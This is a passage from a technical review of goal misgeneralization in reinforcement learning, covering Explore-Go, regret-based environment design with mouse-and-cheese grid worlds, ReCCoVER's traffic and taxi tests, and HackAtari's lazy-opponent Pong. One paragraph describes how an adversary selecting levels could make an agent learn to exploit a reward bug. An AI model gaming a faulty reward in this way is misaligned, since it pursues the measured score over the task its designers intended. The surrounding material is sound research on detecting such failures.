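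$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\theta_{ij}-\bar\theta_j)^2.$$

Suppose two heads both predict that the return is equally likely to be 0 or 1. They agree, so $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}$ is zero even though the outcome is random. If one head instead predicts 0 with certainty and the other predicts 1 with certainty, $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}$ is 0.25. The agent chooses the action with the highest $Q + \varphi\hat\sigma_{\text{epi}}$. Parallel copies of the agent use different values of $\varphi$, so some explore more than others. Jiang and colleagues call this last component temporally equalized exploration (TEE).

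On new Procgen levels, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it builds on. Exploring by total uncertainty, including the random part, worked significantly worse. In the game Crafter, changing only the exploration method of the Rainbow algorithm raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7%. But Crafter generates a new world for every episode, so it does not test whether an agent trained on a limited set of worlds can handle others. EDE also needs more computation because it uses an ensemble.

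### Why extra states can make value estimates worse

Weltevrede and colleagues found that training on more states can make an agent's value estimates less accurate. When they added a small proportion of random moves to DQN's replay buffer in Four Rooms, the average error across all reachable states increased, although the training score hardly changed and the test score improved slightly.

The error comes from the way DQN learns. After a move from $s$ to $s'$, it adjusts its estimate towards the target

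$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The target is accurate only if the estimate for $s'$ is accurate. Suppose the best possible return from $s'$ is 0.8, but the agent has never tried the right action there and estimates 0.2. With no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 0.198 when it should be 0.792. To fit such targets, the network may learn new spurious correlations while training on the extra states removes old ones.

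With Explore-Go, the agent follows its own policy from the state it reaches by exploring, so the rest of the episode provides evidence of how much reward that policy gets from that state. When Weltevrede and colleagues also added the experience from the exploration phase to the replay buffer, value errors rose and test performance fell.

Weltevrede and colleagues made a similar comparison with TEE, which visited a larger share of the possible states and actions than Explore-Go but had larger value errors and did worse on new contexts. Increasing DQN's ordinary exploration bonus also failed to match Explore-Go. The TEE comparison used visit counts instead of EDE's ensemble, so it does not show that Explore-Go is better than the complete method. They also acknowledge that their results do not fully separate the effects of value accuracy and coverage.

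In a later experiment, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained new networks to copy a finished agent in Four Rooms. Half of one dataset came from a pure exploration policy. Networks that learned what the finished agent would do in those states handled new contexts better than networks trained only on its usual episodes. Networks that learned the recorded exploratory actions in the same states did considerably worse.

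### Results across benchmarks

The table includes results from *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work. Its tests on Procgen do not appear in the later version.

| Environment | Algorithm | Training contexts | Effect of Explore-Go on the test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | DQN and PPO | 200 | Significantly better with both |
| ViZDoom, a first-person maze | A version of PPO with memory | Goal in one of 4 positions | Significantly better |
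| Two robot-control tasks, numerical observations | Soft actor-critic | 5 | Slightly better, of doubtful significance |
| The same tasks, image observations | Soft actor-critic with random image cropping | 30 | Significantly better in at least one task |
| Procgen, 16 games | PPO | 200 levels per game | Perhaps better in 3, perhaps worse in 2, no clear difference in 11 |

The steps spent exploring count in all comparisons, so agents with Explore-Go learned from less data than the others, and extra data cannot explain their higher scores.

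The results on Procgen are much weaker than those in Four Rooms. The three games that seemed to improve, Bigfish, Plunder and Starpilot, contain objects that move by themselves, so the scene changes even if the agent explores badly. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploration policy was poor in the other games, which is plausible, but they did not test this by substituting a better one. Most of the later experiments also involve reaching a particular place or position, so it is hard to say how far the benefits extend to other tasks.

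Even in Four Rooms, a PPO agent trained with Explore-Go for 8 million steps scored 0.92 on training contexts but only 0.74 on new ones in 2025 experiments by Weltevrede and colleagues. Averaging ten networks that had learned to copy this agent from more varied starting states raised the score on new contexts significantly, but required about 12% more environment steps.

### What a higher test score proves

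The experimenters built the shortcut into the cross, so they knew what it was. But an agent that fails on a white background might have relied on colour, or the new background might have disrupted its network in some other way. A more direct test would show the agent a familiar colour in an arm where it had not seen that colour on its best routes. If the agent then made the move that used to go with the colour, it would clearly be following the shortcut.

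Nobody identified a specific shortcut in Four Rooms, so a higher score could have several explanations. An agent that has practised from many cells may be better at recovering from a wrong turn. Jiang and colleagues give this as one reason exploration helps, since agents in new levels often drift into states that ordinary training rarely visits. Varied data can also act as a general regularizer, stopping the network from fitting its training examples too closely, whatever cues they contain.

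An experiment in the 2025 work tested whether the variety has to be targeted. A robot arm had to reach a goal, and each of the four training contexts had a different shoulder angle and starting pose. Networks that copied a trained agent's usual episodes scored 0.39 in new contexts. Adding episodes in which every pose appeared at every angle raised the score to 0.48, and adding random poses raised it to 0.49. Random variety therefore worked as well as variety designed to break the link between pose and angle. But the test score was still less than half the training score of about 1.1, and the improvement does not show whether the networks had used that link.

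A shortcut can also keep working in test contexts drawn from the same distribution as the training contexts. In the standard version of CoinRun, the coin is at the end of the test levels too, so an agent that has only learned to run right could score very well on them. To find out which cue the agent is following, someone has to propose one and change it, as Suau and colleagues did when they swapped the signal in the network's input.

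### Rare states that exploration misses

Even when some reachable states break a correlation, they may be too rare to matter. Suppose the exploration phase ended equally often in each of 10,000 states, and a shortcut failed in 20 of them. Only 0.2% of episodes would start from a state where the shortcut fails, because even coverage gives those states no more weight than any others. That is well below the 1% to 10% of distinguishing levels that agents needed in the grid worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, though the comparison is rough because levels and starting states are different units.

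The problem is worse for distant states. With $K = 50$ and whole numbers of steps, the exploration phase lasts at least 40 steps in about 22% of episodes (11 of 51), so a state 40 steps away will seldom be a starting point, even if the exploration policy goes straight to it. Random exploration is even less likely to get there, for the same reason that noise failed to break the habit in Key2Door and random play almost never completed the 20-step chain.

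Clearing the agent's memory after the exploration phase could cause a different problem. In the Frozen T-Maze, this would erase the signal, so the agent would begin in an unusual cell without the information it needed to choose a goal. Explore-Go would have to preserve the signal to teach the agent to keep using it.

Uniform coverage of a large environment can be infeasible or very wasteful, so *Behavioral Exploration* (2025) proposes concentrating on the kinds of behaviour found in demonstrations. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) similarly argues that language-model agents benefit from coverage only when it concentrates on states relevant to success. Both approaches could greatly reduce exploration, but they might also exclude the states that expose a shortcut. If a demonstrator's habits created the spurious correlation, that correlation is most likely to fail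 in states the demonstrator rarely visited.

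## Letting an adversary choose the training levels

Explore-Go gives a rare revealing state no more weight than any other. In unsupervised environment design (UED), a second program, often called the adversary, keeps choosing or editing levels to suit the current agent. It can look for levels where the agent does worse than it could, and make the agent practise on them. Researchers developed UED mainly to help agents cope with unfamiliar levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether it also stops agents from learning the wrong goal. They proved that an ideal version would, then measured how close existing algorithms come to that ideal.

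### A mouse that heads for the corner

Their simplest environment, Cheese in the Corner, is a version of the maze game from Langosco and colleagues. A mouse moves through a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. The episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, which earns a reward of 1, or after 128 steps. In ordinary training levels, the cheese is in the top left corner. The shortest path to the cheese is therefore also the shortest path to the corner, so pursuing either goal earns the same reward.

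The stand-in goal here is reaching the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a number $C$ to measure how clearly a level separates the two goals. In a $C$-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal scores more than $C$ below the best possible return on the true goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level with the cheese in the middle of the maze is usually distinguishing, since a mouse can go straight to the corner and stay there until time runs out.

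The definition requires only one such policy because the stand-in goal may not determine what the agent does. If walls block the corner, for instance, no policy can reach it, so all policies do equally well on the stand-in goal, including some that get the cheese.

Distinguishing levels make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels and a fraction $\beta$ of the levels the agent meets after training. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

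### Average return and worst-case regret

Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on the true goal in level $\theta$. The regret of the policy in that level is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

For a distribution of levels $\Lambda$, $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ and $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ are the averages of these quantities over the levels drawn from it.

Standard training aims for the maximum expected value (MEV), the highest average return on a fixed training distribution. The analysis accepts any policy within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of it:

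$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon.$$

The alternative is minimax expected regret (MMER). It judges each policy on the distribution where that policy's regret is highest, and accepts those whose worst case is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable:

$$\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda) \le \min_{\pi'} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi';\Lambda) + \varepsilon.$$

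The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalizes how an average return can mask a shortcut. With returns scaled from 0 to 1, if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one policy acceptable under MEV pursues the stand-in goal optimally after training and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best possible return on the true goal.

The second theorem states that every policy acceptable under MMER satisfies

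$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon.$$

Because the mazes are fully visible, one policy can recognize each level and act optimally in it. That policy has zero regret on every level, so the minimum on the right-hand side of the MMER condition is zero. An acceptable policy's regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution, including the one used after training.

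This result does not involve the stand-in goal, so nobody has to guess what the agent might be learning instead. Conversely, a policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every possible distribution of levels must be acceptable under MMER.

### The same policy under both objectives

In an invented example, the tolerance is 0.02 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner does perfectly in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels, it averages a return of 0.05 because it occasionally runs into the cheese, while the best possible return is 0.95.

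The policy loses 0.9 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is $0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.009$. This is within the tolerance, so MEV accepts it. If every level after training is distinguishing, the loss rises to 0.9 per level.

An adversary that maximizes regret would select only distinguishing levels, where the loss of 0.9 far exceeds the tolerance of 0.02. MMER therefore rules out the policy, even if such levels are extremely rare in the original training distribution. With a fixed distribution, the policy would be ruled out only if more than about 2.2% of the levels were distinguishing, since $0.022 \times 0.9 \approx 0.02$.

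This assumes that the adversary always finds the worst levels. If the regret of the levels it picks is up to $\delta$ below the worst case, the bound on the policy's loss becomes $\varepsilon + \delta$. A small $\delta$ weakens the bound only slightly, but the bound becomes useless if the adversary misses all the distinguishing levels. In the example, $\delta$ would then be about 0.9, and the theorem would allow a loss of 0.92.

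### Why the adversary does not simply pick the hardest levels

An adversary could instead look for levels where the agent's return is lowest. The corner-seeking mouse gets a low return when the cheese is elsewhere, but every policy scores zero in the random mazes that have walls all round the cheese. An adversary that minimizes return has no reason to prefer a solvable level to one of these impossible ones, whereas an adversary that maximizes regret would avoid them because their regret is zero.

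Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by replacing the regret score in their algorithms with the negative of the agent's return. For most training distributions in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of freshly generated ordinary levels. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels, presumably because they rarely received any reward to learn from.

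Some newer systems still minimize return. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model proposes several changes to the current environment, and the program keeps the version in which a mixture of the existing policies does worst. Systems that minimize return need a separate way to exclude impossible levels.

Savage proposed minimax regret in decision theory in 1951, and it is not always the most cautious choice. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) points out that a decision chosen to minimize regret may protect less against the worst scenario than one that ignores the uncertainty. This conflict arises when a single decision has to serve several scenarios, so it does not occur in a fully visible maze, where one policy can act optimally in each level.

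### How the algorithms choose levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three training methods. All three used PPO and the same network, and updated the policy on the same number of steps.

Domain randomization draws a new batch of levels from the fixed training distribution in each cycle, without an adversary. PPO then updates the policy from the agent's experience in those levels.

Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) adds a buffer, which here held 4,096 levels. At each cycle the program does one of two things:

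1. About two-thirds of the time, it draws new levels from the training distribution, runs the current policy in them and estimates its regret. The agent does not learn from these runs. The program keeps the levels with the highest regret.
2. The rest of the time, it draws levels from the buffer, favouring those with the highest regret. PPO updates the policy on them, and the program updates their regret estimates.

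The original version of prioritized level replay trained the agent on new levels as well as replayed ones. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) notes that this version had no guarantee of robustness, and shows how to provide one by training only on replayed levels. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) calls this change counterintuitive because it discards usable experience. But an agent that also trains on new levels is partly optimizing its average return on the original distribution. Removing them lets the adversary choose all of the agent's training levels. If the agent and adversary then reach an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing alone, the agent has a minimax regret policy.

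Robust PLR can only keep levels that the generator happens to produce, so *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes it as a random search for levels with high regret.

ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", searches more actively. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced it, and it has the same guarantee at equilibrium. It follows the two steps of robust PLR, here in equal proportions, and adds another after each training update:

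3. The program makes random edits to the levels the agent has just trained on, runs the current policy in the edited versions without training, and keeps those with high regret.

In the mouse experiments, ACCEL edited a level by making 12 small changes, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. In the main tests these edits never moved the cheese, so ACCEL could make many variations of a distinguishing level it already had, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

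### Estimating the regret

Both adversarial methods need the agent's regret in each level, which depends on the best possible return there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two estimators. The first, max-latest, works in any environment:

$$\hat G_{\text{max-latest}} = (\text{highest return so far in this level}) - (\text{current policy's average return}).$$

The second, oracle-latest, replaces the first term with the true maximum return. In the cheese environments, a program calculates this from the shortest path between the mouse and the cheese. If that path has $d$ steps, the maximum return is $\gamma^{d-1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.999. This estimator stands in for a better method than is currently available for most tasks.

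The oracle and max-latest estimates can differ widely on a distinguishing level. If the cheese is nine steps away and the mouse always goes to the corner instead, the best possible return is $0.999^8 = 0.992$, and so is the oracle estimate. But if the mouse has never reached the cheese in that level, its highest return so far is 0, and so is the max-latest estimate. The adversary then has no reason to keep the level until the mouse finds the cheese by accident.

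Max-latest can also overestimate regret when luck affects the outcome. If a level gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random whatever the agent does, the best expected return is 0.5 and true regret is zero. After one episode with a return of 1, max-latest stays at $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. An adversary using it could fill its buffer with such levels, much as the loss reward of Volodin and colleagues could attract an agent to noise. The grid-world experiments did not test this because every move in them has a fixed result.

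Other estimators take more computation. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several. PAIRED, an early UED algorithm, trains a second agent and uses its return in place of the true maximum. FARR uses PPO to find the best policy separately for each environment setting it evaluates. With limited computation, getting more accurate estimates therefore means examining fewer levels.

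Some researchers have replaced regret with learnability, a score that favours levels the agent solves some of the time but has not mastered. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability to choose levels, noting that exact regret is intractable in complex environments. Nobody had tested learnability against goal misgeneralization when Abdel Sadek and colleagues published their work. It may share the weakness of max-latest, because a mouse that always goes to the corner never solves most distinguishing levels, so those levels would score low.

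### Results in three environments

The other two environments were Cheese on a Dish and Keys and Chests. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish are together at a random place in ordinary levels and apart in distinguishing ones. Reaching either object ends the episode, but only the cheese gives a reward. In Keys and Chests, the mouse is rewarded for opening chests and uses one key to open each. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that values keys for themselves wastes time collecting more than it can use.

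The experimenters varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and tested the trained agents in distinguishing levels. In the table, "estimated regret" means max-latest and "exact regret" means oracle-latest.

| Environment | Share that domain randomization needed | Adversarial methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | All succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
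| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Succeeded at lower shares than domain randomization |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL with exact regret succeeded at every positive share tested; ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization |

ACCEL with exact regret also succeeded in the two cheese environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels. The lowest share was 0.001%, or one level in 100,000. With the published settings, a run of 200 million training steps would draw about 1.6 million new levels, assuming each batch has one level for each of the 256 parallel copies of the environment. Only about 16 of them would be distinguishing. Domain randomization would encounter roughly as many, but would train on each batch once and discard it, while ACCEL could keep these levels and make variations of them.

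The adversaries' choices support this explanation. In almost every case, they presented distinguishing levels to the agent much more often than random sampling would have. The exception was Keys and Chests with estimated regret, where neither robust PLR nor ACCEL did. The distinguishing levels in that game contain few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high return by chance, and max-latest underestimates how much better it could do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's ability to edit levels made this worse. An adversary that can multiply the levels it selects will also multiply the wrong ones if its estimates are biased. Robust PLR with the same estimator was less affected.

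Calculating the exact maximum in Keys and Chests required a special program that checked 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level. This is feasible in a small grid, but in few realistic tasks. The best result is therefore evidence of what ACCEL could do with accurate regret estimates, while the max-latest results are a better guide to its current performance.

The agents scored low in these tests mainly because they pursued the wrong goal. They still did well in ordinary levels. In levels that distinguished the true goal from a stand-in goal, agents with low returns on the true goal tended to score highly on the stand-in, which the experimenters measured but never rewarded. In Keys and Chests, the experimenters counted the keys the mouse was carrying, because it could use at most three.

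For one trained agent from each setting in Cheese in the Corner, the experimenters kept the walls and the mouse's starting position fixed and tried 122 positions for the cheese. Better algorithms and larger shares of distinguishing levels generally let the mouse find the cheese in more places, but even some successful agents failed at some positions. An average score can hide these failures, which the minimax objective is supposed to prevent.

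### Longer training and more conspicuous cues

The adversarial methods used more simulation than domain randomization. For each batch of levels that the agent learned from, they ran about two more batches only to estimate regret, so 200 million training steps required roughly 600 million steps in total. Training took about 80 minutes in the cheese environments, compared with 40 for domain randomization.

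An experiment in Cheese on a Dish suggests that the extra steps do not explain the advantage. Abdel Sadek and colleagues continued domain randomization for 1.5 billion steps. When 0.1% of the levels were distinguishing, the agent gradually stopped pursuing the dish. With a smaller share of these levels, the improvement tapered off, and the agent never became as reliable as the agents most adversarial methods produced within 200 million steps. These results are averages over only three runs.

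The 1% threshold in that environment also depends on how conspicuous the dish is. The mouse observes several grids of zeros and ones that show where different objects are. In the main tests, six grids showed the dish and one showed the cheese, which made the dish an easier cue to learn. With only one grid for the dish, all methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even at small shares. Extra grids made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the adversarial methods.

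The first theorem leaves out such effects, and the order of training may matter too. Brown and Young found that when an agent trains on one goal and then on another that shares a feature with it, the agent values the second goal's new feature much less than it otherwise would. A similar effect could matter in UED if the adversary finds its first distinguishing levels only after the agent has learned to value the stand-in goal, but no experiment has tested this.

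### When the cheese never leaves the corner

If the training distribution contains no distinguishing levels, robust PLR has none to amplify and fails, as domain randomization does. The main version of ACCEL also fails in this case, because its edits don't move the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested other kinds of edits. In an unrestricted version, ACCEL made 11 small changes to a level and then moved the cheese to a random position. In Keys and Chests, the last change instead randomly made either keys or chests scarce. The unrestricted version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even when the training distribution contained none, and it worked with both regret estimators. In this setup, being able to create distinguishing levels mattered more than estimating regret accurately.

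In another version, the last edit made the level distinguishing only with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise returned the cheese to the corner. This did worse than the main version, which never moved the cheese. With $\alpha$ at 1%, for example, 99 of every 100 edited copies of a distinguishing level would have become ordinary again, so the adversary could hardly build on the distinguishing levels it found. A third version mixed the two kinds of editing and generally performed between the other two.

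The unrestricted version succeeded, but someone who can write an edit that moves the cheese to a random place can also write a level generator that does so, and domain randomization works well when every training level is distinguishing. An adversary would be more useful if the editor could change hundreds of features and nobody knew which of them mattered. These experiments did not test that case, because every edited level received the one change that broke the correlation.

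In a further test, the distinguishing levels broke the correlation only partly. They placed the cheese within a small square around the corner, while the final test placed it anywhere. Domain randomization did badly for every size of square. The adversarial methods again trained more on the distinguishing levels, and some of their agents learned to find cheese outside the square. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because it covers only levels available to the adversary.

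### Hidden information

The second theorem assumes that the agent can see everything about its level. If it cannot, even the best policy may have some regret. For example, in some levels the agent might have to choose between two identical doors, only one of which leads to a reward of 1. Whatever it does, its worst-case expected regret is at least 0.5. An adversary maximizing regret could present these levels indefinitely. If the agent also had a regret of 0.4 whenever the cheese was away from the corner, its worst-case regret would still be 0.5, and the objective would give it no incentive to improve on the cheese levels.

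In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe this as a general problem with minimax regret. Once the agent reaches the lowest possible bound on regret, the adversary samples only levels whose regret cannot be reduced, and learning stagnates even if the agent could still improve on other levels. They propose a refinement called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret.

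Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to partly visible environments by adding a term to the permitted loss. This term is the unavoidable regret in the adversary's worst levels minus the unavoidable regret in the levels the agent meets after training. In the example with the doors, the term is 0.5 if the agent later meets only fully visible mazes, so a very poor policy would still satisfy the guarantee. They expect a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues to fix this.

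### What has to be true outside a grid world

The method works only if the agent can train in distinguishing levels once the adversary has found them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that simulators and generative models already provide a very wide range of training situations. If none of the accessible levels is distinguishing, they suggest other approaches, such as one by Trinh and colleagues in which the agent asks an expert for help when it detects an unfamiliar situation.

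A wide range of possible levels also makes the search harder. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, study settings where a small subset of levels requires a much more complex policy. They argue that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, especially in larger environments. They also want to give the level generator more frequent feedback so that it can learn which of its choices made a level difficult. Their new estimator, maximized negative advantage, outperformed existing ones, and combining it with their level generator consistently beat earlier methods. These results are encouraging for cases like Keys and Chests, but they concern general performance and do not establish that the estimator finds levels where an agent pursues the wrong goal.

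Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that UED will improve as machine learning does, because a more capable system should also make a more capable adversary. In their results, better adversaries mostly did produce more robust agents, but in Keys and Chests the more flexible adversary did worse when its regret estimates were poor.

Low regret doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome either. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that measuring results against optimal performance cannot distinguish an imperfect agent from a harmful one. They propose comparing the agent's performance with the value obtained when no agent is deployed. In a hypothetical level where the best return is 0.03 and deploying no agent yields 0.02, a policy that earns 0.01 satisfies the second theorem with a tolerance of 0.02, but does worse than no agent.

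The method also requires a correct reward signal in distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reply that research on spurious correlations in supervised learning makes similar assumptions. They suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage safe behaviour there.

An adversary can make a faulty reward more harmful. Suppose a bug in one rare level lets an agent collect a large reward without completing the task. A policy that does the task properly has high measured regret in that level. An adversary that estimates regret accurately would select the level repeatedly, and the agent would learn to exploit the bug. Under domain randomization, the same level might be too rare to have much effect.

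## Altering the environment of a finished agent: taxi, traffic and Atari

An adversary that chooses levels can only help an agent that is still training, but a tester can alter the environment of a finished agent. Langosco and colleagues did this with the coin in CoinRun, though they already knew which correlation to break. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) is an attempt to search for such correlations systematically, in small tasks where every feature has a name. A research group in Darmstadt has worked less formally, editing Atari games by hand and comparing how agents and people cope with the changes.

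### Choosing which states to test

Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the problem with a program that decides which patients need urgent care. Heart attacks often cause arm pain, so the program may learn to treat arm pain as an emergency, even in a patient with a minor arm injury. It should ignore arm pain when a patient is having a heart attack, but must consider it when treating an injured arm. De Haan and colleagues searched for one set of causes that held throughout a task, whereas ReCCoVER allows the right features to differ from state to state.

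The procedure starts with a trained policy $\pi$, its value function $V^\pi$ and a list of features. It then has five steps:

1. The program runs the policy and picks out the critical states. A state $s$ is critical if $V^\pi(s) > V^\pi(s')$ for every state $s'$ that the agent can reach from $s$ with one action.
2. It trains a single network to act on any subset of features, as de Haan and colleagues did, but the network learns from reward, using DQN, instead of copying an expert.
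3. For each critical state, it creates alternative environments. Each one starts in that state but forces one feature to take a different value.
4. It discards alterations that lead to familiar states. If a state occurs $n$ times in the agent's recorded experience, its novelty is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1 if it never occurs. The program keeps only states whose novelty exceeds a threshold.
5. It runs the original policy and the subset policies for $k$ steps in each remaining environment. It flags the critical state if some subset policy earns a much higher return than the original.

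With the published threshold of 0.9, a state passes the novelty filter only if it appears at most once in the recordings, because a state that appears twice has a novelty of about 0.71. The filter therefore concentrates the tests on combinations of features the agent has hardly ever encountered.

The last step compares policies because an alteration can make a task impossible. If a taxi's new destination is unreachable, every policy fails and the program flags nothing. But if a policy that ignores one feature succeeds where the original fails, the task was possible and the ignored feature probably caused the failure.

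A critical state is usually one where the agent is about to collect a large reward, because its value includes that reward and the values of the states that follow do not. Testing only critical states saves a great deal of work, but it can miss dangerous states. Gajcin and Dusparic motivate the idea of critical states with a self-driving car close to a collision. By their definition, that state would probably not be critical, since braking leads to a safer state with a higher value.

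### The vehicle that drives through a red light

In one of the two tests, an agent drives through a small grid behind another vehicle and has to pass a traffic light and reach a goal. It receives a reward of −1 for each step, +10 for crossing the light correctly and +10 for reaching the goal. A collision or driving through a red light gives −10 and ends the episode. The agent observes six features: its own location, the goal's location, the other vehicle's location and current action, and the light's location and colour.

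The vehicle ahead normally obeys the traffic light, so an agent can do well by copying that vehicle. To make sure their agent learned to do this, Gajcin and Dusparic randomized the light's colour in the agent's observations during training. The colour then carried no information, so the agent had to rely on the vehicle.

ReCCoVER found two critical states, one at the traffic light and one a step away from the goal. It generated an average of 14 alternative environments for each. In one of them, the light is red but the vehicle ahead keeps driving. A vehicle that always obeys the light never produces this combination, so the combination has the maximum novelty of 1. ReCCoVER then runs each policy for a single step. The table compares the policy that copies the vehicle ahead with one that ignores that vehicle's action. The last row is an inference from the rules, since the published results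 do not describe that case.

| Light | Vehicle ahead | Policy that copies the vehicle | Policy that ignores the vehicle's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Green | Drives | Drives | Drives |
| Red | Drives | Drives through the red light, at a cost of 10 | Waits, at a cost of 1 |
| Green | Waits | Waits | Might hit the vehicle, at a cost of 10 |

The program flagged the state at the light because of the difference in the third row. It did not flag the state near the goal, where the light no longer matters. The fourth row shows that the agent still needs the vehicle's action to avoid collisions, so a developer should not simply remove it from the agent's inputs.

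Gajcin and Dusparic therefore trained a new policy that relied on the light whenever it was red and on the vehicle in all other states. They trained it in an environment where the vehicle sometimes ran the red light, because otherwise the agent could not have encountered all the situations it needed to learn about. ReCCoVER did not flag the new policy.

The other test uses a taxi that picks up a passenger in a 5-by-5 grid and drives to one of four destinations. Gajcin and Dusparic added a description of the passenger that usually matched the destination, then randomized the destination during training so that the agent learned to use the description instead. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and created an average of 8.81 alternative environments for each. It flagged four states, one for each destination, in which the taxi had arrived and was about to drop off the passenger. When ReCCoVER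 changed the destination, the agent did much worse than a policy that ignored the description. ReCCoVER flagged no states in which the taxi was about to pick up a passenger, since the destination does not matter yet.

These results show that the procedure can detect strong reliance on a wrong feature when the experimenters have deliberately created it, but not how well it would detect weaker reliance that an agent developed by itself. Gajcin and Dusparic also did part of the work by hand. They tested only 4 of the 32 possible feature subsets in the taxi task and 3 of 64 in the traffic task, and these short lists included the policy that revealed the fault. After the program flagged a state, they worked out by hand which other states the agent should change its features in. They call the work exploratory and hope to automate these steps.

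### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The Atari example uses SCoBots, a type of agent presented in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). SCoBots first extract named concepts from the game, such as the distance between two objects, and then use them to choose actions. The experimenters could turn the rules for choosing actions into a decision tree that people could read. In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. The tree for Pong based the agent's moves on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's.

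This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The paddle's height is therefore a good estimate of the ball's height. It may even be a more reliable signal than the ball itself, because the ball flickers on the screen.

A simple formula illustrates why ordinary play cannot reveal which signal an agent uses. Suppose it aims its paddle at the height

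$$h = a\,y_{\text{ball}} + b\,y_{\text{opponent}}.$$

While the opponent stays level with the ball, $h = (a+b)\,y_{\text{ball}}$, so all agents with $a+b=1$ play the same way, whether they follow the ball, the opponent or both. Now suppose the ball is at a height of 80 and the opponent has stopped at 20. An agent that follows only the ball goes to 80, one that follows only the opponent goes to 20, and one that weights them equally goes to 50. The last two miss, so an agent can fail even if it partly follows the ball.

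*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) creates such a situation with a "lazy" opponent that returns the ball and then stands still until the agent hits it back. The agent can't produce this situation through its own actions, unlike the detours in the Frozen T-Maze, because the normal opponent always follows the ball.

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so Delfosse and colleagues change the contents of the game's memory while it runs. Finding the right memory cell takes some investigation. Pong, for example, stores the height of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50, but only changing cell 21 moves the paddle, because the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step. To make the opponent lazy, their program resets the opponent's paddle to the height at which it hit the ball whenever the ball is heading for the agent.

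PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong scored an average of 16.0 there but −12.6 against the lazy opponent. Random play scored about −20, so the agents had lost most of their advantage over it. Agents trained against the lazy opponent from the start scored 18.1, so the altered game was not too hard for the algorithm to learn.

Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a network's choice, would not have revealed the fault. They highlighted the ball and both paddles but do not show how the agent uses each object, so they could wrongly suggest that it understands the game.

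### Simpler games and human players

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to 17 games, testing agents on one to four variations of each. HackAtari had by then grown from 50 variations of 16 games to more than 224 variations of 33 games. The detailed results cover 32 variations, though the count is sometimes given as 30 in the main text. Some of these variations change colours, while others change how objects move, remove enemies or rearrange a maze.

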